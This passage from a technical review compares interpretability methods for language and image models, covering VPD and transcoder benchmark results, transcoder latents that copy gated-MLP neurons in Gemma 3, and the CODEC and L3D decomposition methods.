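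The local loss tests the distance explanation more directly. It raised VPD's intruder score by only 0.02 to 0.06, and on Qwen it also increased the overlap between pieces. With the cutoff of 0.1, it raised the score from 0.22 to 0.38 on Gemma and from 0.26 to 0.34 on Qwen, but lowered it on GPT-2. A local signal therefore seems to help in larger models, but VPD still scores lower than ASPD.

To test the causal criterion more directly, Cao and colleagues added random masks to the PD Transcoder's training. The transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2, from 0.29 to 0.24 on Gemma and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Its editing and matching scores also fell on all three models.

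This is evidence against adding random masks to a transcoder, but the PD Transcoder lacks two things that make the masks workable in VPD. First, VPD can raise a piece's importance when a mask does damage, whereas the PD Transcoder has a fixed average of 32 active pieces, so counting one more as needed means dropping another. Second, more than 24,000 of its pieces are inactive on a typical token, and this version did not require all the pieces to add up to the original weights. When Cao and colleagues tested that requirement separately, it lowered the intruder score on all three models but raised the matching score on GPT-2 from 0.94 to 1.14.

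Removing the masks from VPD with the local loss lowered the intruder score from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 but raised it slightly on the larger models. It also lowered the ratio for editing single features on all three models, for example from 1.1 to 0.4 on Qwen. The masks may therefore help to some extent to produce pieces that researchers can remove independently, as intended. Cao and colleagues still think the removal-based loss is valuable in principle, partly because it should prevent feature splitting.

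VPD may also have been under-tuned. Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate and importance penalty for all three models, although they found that the penalty was often too weak or too strong. For VPD with the local loss, they automatically adjusted the penalty towards an active count of 32, but they did not do this for plain VPD. In a separate check, the adjustment did not improve plain VPD, so a wrong active count is unlikely to explain its low scores. Other causes are still possible, including shorter training, since Cao and colleagues used less than a sixth as many tokens as Bushnaq and colleagues.

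The study is strong evidence that applying VPD fairly directly to one matrix does not work well in these larger models. It is much weaker evidence against causal importance as a definition of what a model uses, because the best methods also differ from VPD in their training signal, their gates and how much the original weights constrain them.

### Latents that copy neurons

Transcoders do better on these larger models, but this does not show whether their latents correspond to parts of the model. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers that the transcoders imitate.

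These models have gated MLP layers, where each neuron multiplies two read-outs of the input. When a neuron responds strongly, it behaves roughly as if it read one direction for positive responses and another for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski classified a latent as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

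Such latents often make up a small part of the dictionary but fire frequently. The table covers transcoders with about 262,000 latents each, taken from two-thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

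Neuron features take up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, partly because these models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder's width stays the same. Neuron features are much less common in early layers, where their share of firings can be close to zero.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of its MLP layer. The Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. It can expose a difference that the outputs hide. Suppose that a layer copies three inputs to three outputs, and a transcoder replaces it with one latent that reads the average and writes it to every output. On the input $(1,1,1)$ both give $(1,1,1)$. The layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, while every entry of the transcoder's is $\tfrac13$. If we treat the two matrices as long vectors, their cosine similarity is

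$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3\times1}\approx0.58.$$

For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other latents alone scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the same number of the model's strongest neurons generally matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

Interference also affects the layer's Jacobian, so it could partly explain a low score. But a sparse set of neurons scores higher despite leaving out most of the interference too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small input changes, so the other latents might better predict the effects of larger changes.

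Their results from different random starting values are harder to explain as interference. Most latents without a matching neuron had no close counterpart in a second training run. In TopK transcoders, the read directions of these latents also stayed fairly close to their starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, but in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from theirs.

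When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the latents at neuron directions, 92% ended training with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss either way, but faster from the neuron directions. Two dictionaries with very different latents can therefore reach the same training loss.

A latent's firing is better evidence of a part in the model itself when the latent also matches a neuron. Such a latent can have a clear causal role. Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.3% of a set of addition problems correctly, but only 30.6% after Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the neuron features involved in arithmetic. For other latents, firing shows that the transcoder uses a direction to reproduce the layer's output, but not that the model has a corresponding part.

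The other latents can still be useful for describing text. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in Gemma 3 4B. They chose the latent that best detected each pair, and its strongest example contained the pair 75.6% of the time. The figure for the best neurons was close to zero. A latent can therefore identify a meaningful pattern in the text without showing how the layer computes its response.

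The results do not favour VPD either, since its pieces also vary between training runs and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test any parameter decomposition. The findings make the model's existing neurons a more serious alternative to both methods, although many neurons still respond to several unrelated things when they fire less strongly.

### Contributions and gradients

Researchers can also look for sparsity in how much each neuron contributes to the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call their method CODEC. A simple estimate of neuron $j$'s contribution is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

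$$c_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

If one neuron has an activation of 3 and a slope of 0, and another has an activation of 1 and a slope of 2, both fire, but their contributions are 0 and 2.

The slope can be misleading when a response has levelled off, as happened with APD's attributions. Melander and colleagues therefore mainly used integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a baseline. In the earlier example, two redundant parts each write 1 into a unit with response $\min(s,1)$. The slope at the final total of 2 is zero, so the simple estimate gives both parts zero. Along a path from zero, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients give each part 0.5. These contributions add up to the response of 1 and match one of the answers that the strict condition allows.

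CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of neurons that act together. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Melander and colleagues found that contributions were sparser than activations at every layer they examined. Contribution-based groups were also better than activation-based groups for choosing which channels to remove or keep. For example, removing the 2% of channels most important to the "black widow" groups made the model much worse at recognising that spider but had little effect on other classes.

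This criterion is closer to causal importance than to firing, because a neuron counts only if it affects a chosen output. But CODEC does not divide the weights, and it estimates effects from gradients without requiring the output to be preserved under every combination of removals. Melander and colleagues' main results are for image models, so they do not show how well contribution sparsity would work for language.

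Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) looks for sparsity in gradients with respect to the weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) compute how a small change to each weight would alter the difference between the model's output on one example and its output on another, chosen at random. L3D then learns a set of directions in parameter space, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct this gradient for each example.

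L3D is also closer to causal importance than to activation sparsity, because it counts a direction as active when moving the weights along it would change the output. But L3D tests small changes to the weights, while causal importance depends on what happens when a mechanism is removed. L3D's directions do not have to sum to the original weights, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary. The experimenter also chooses how many directions are active, as with a TopK transcoder.

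L3D recovered the expected directions in a toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, though it left 19% of the gradient unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues then applied it to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, where 100 directions left 40% of the gradient unexplained. Many of these directions had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". Like APD, L3D depends on gradients at the current weights, so it can miss saturated mechanisms.
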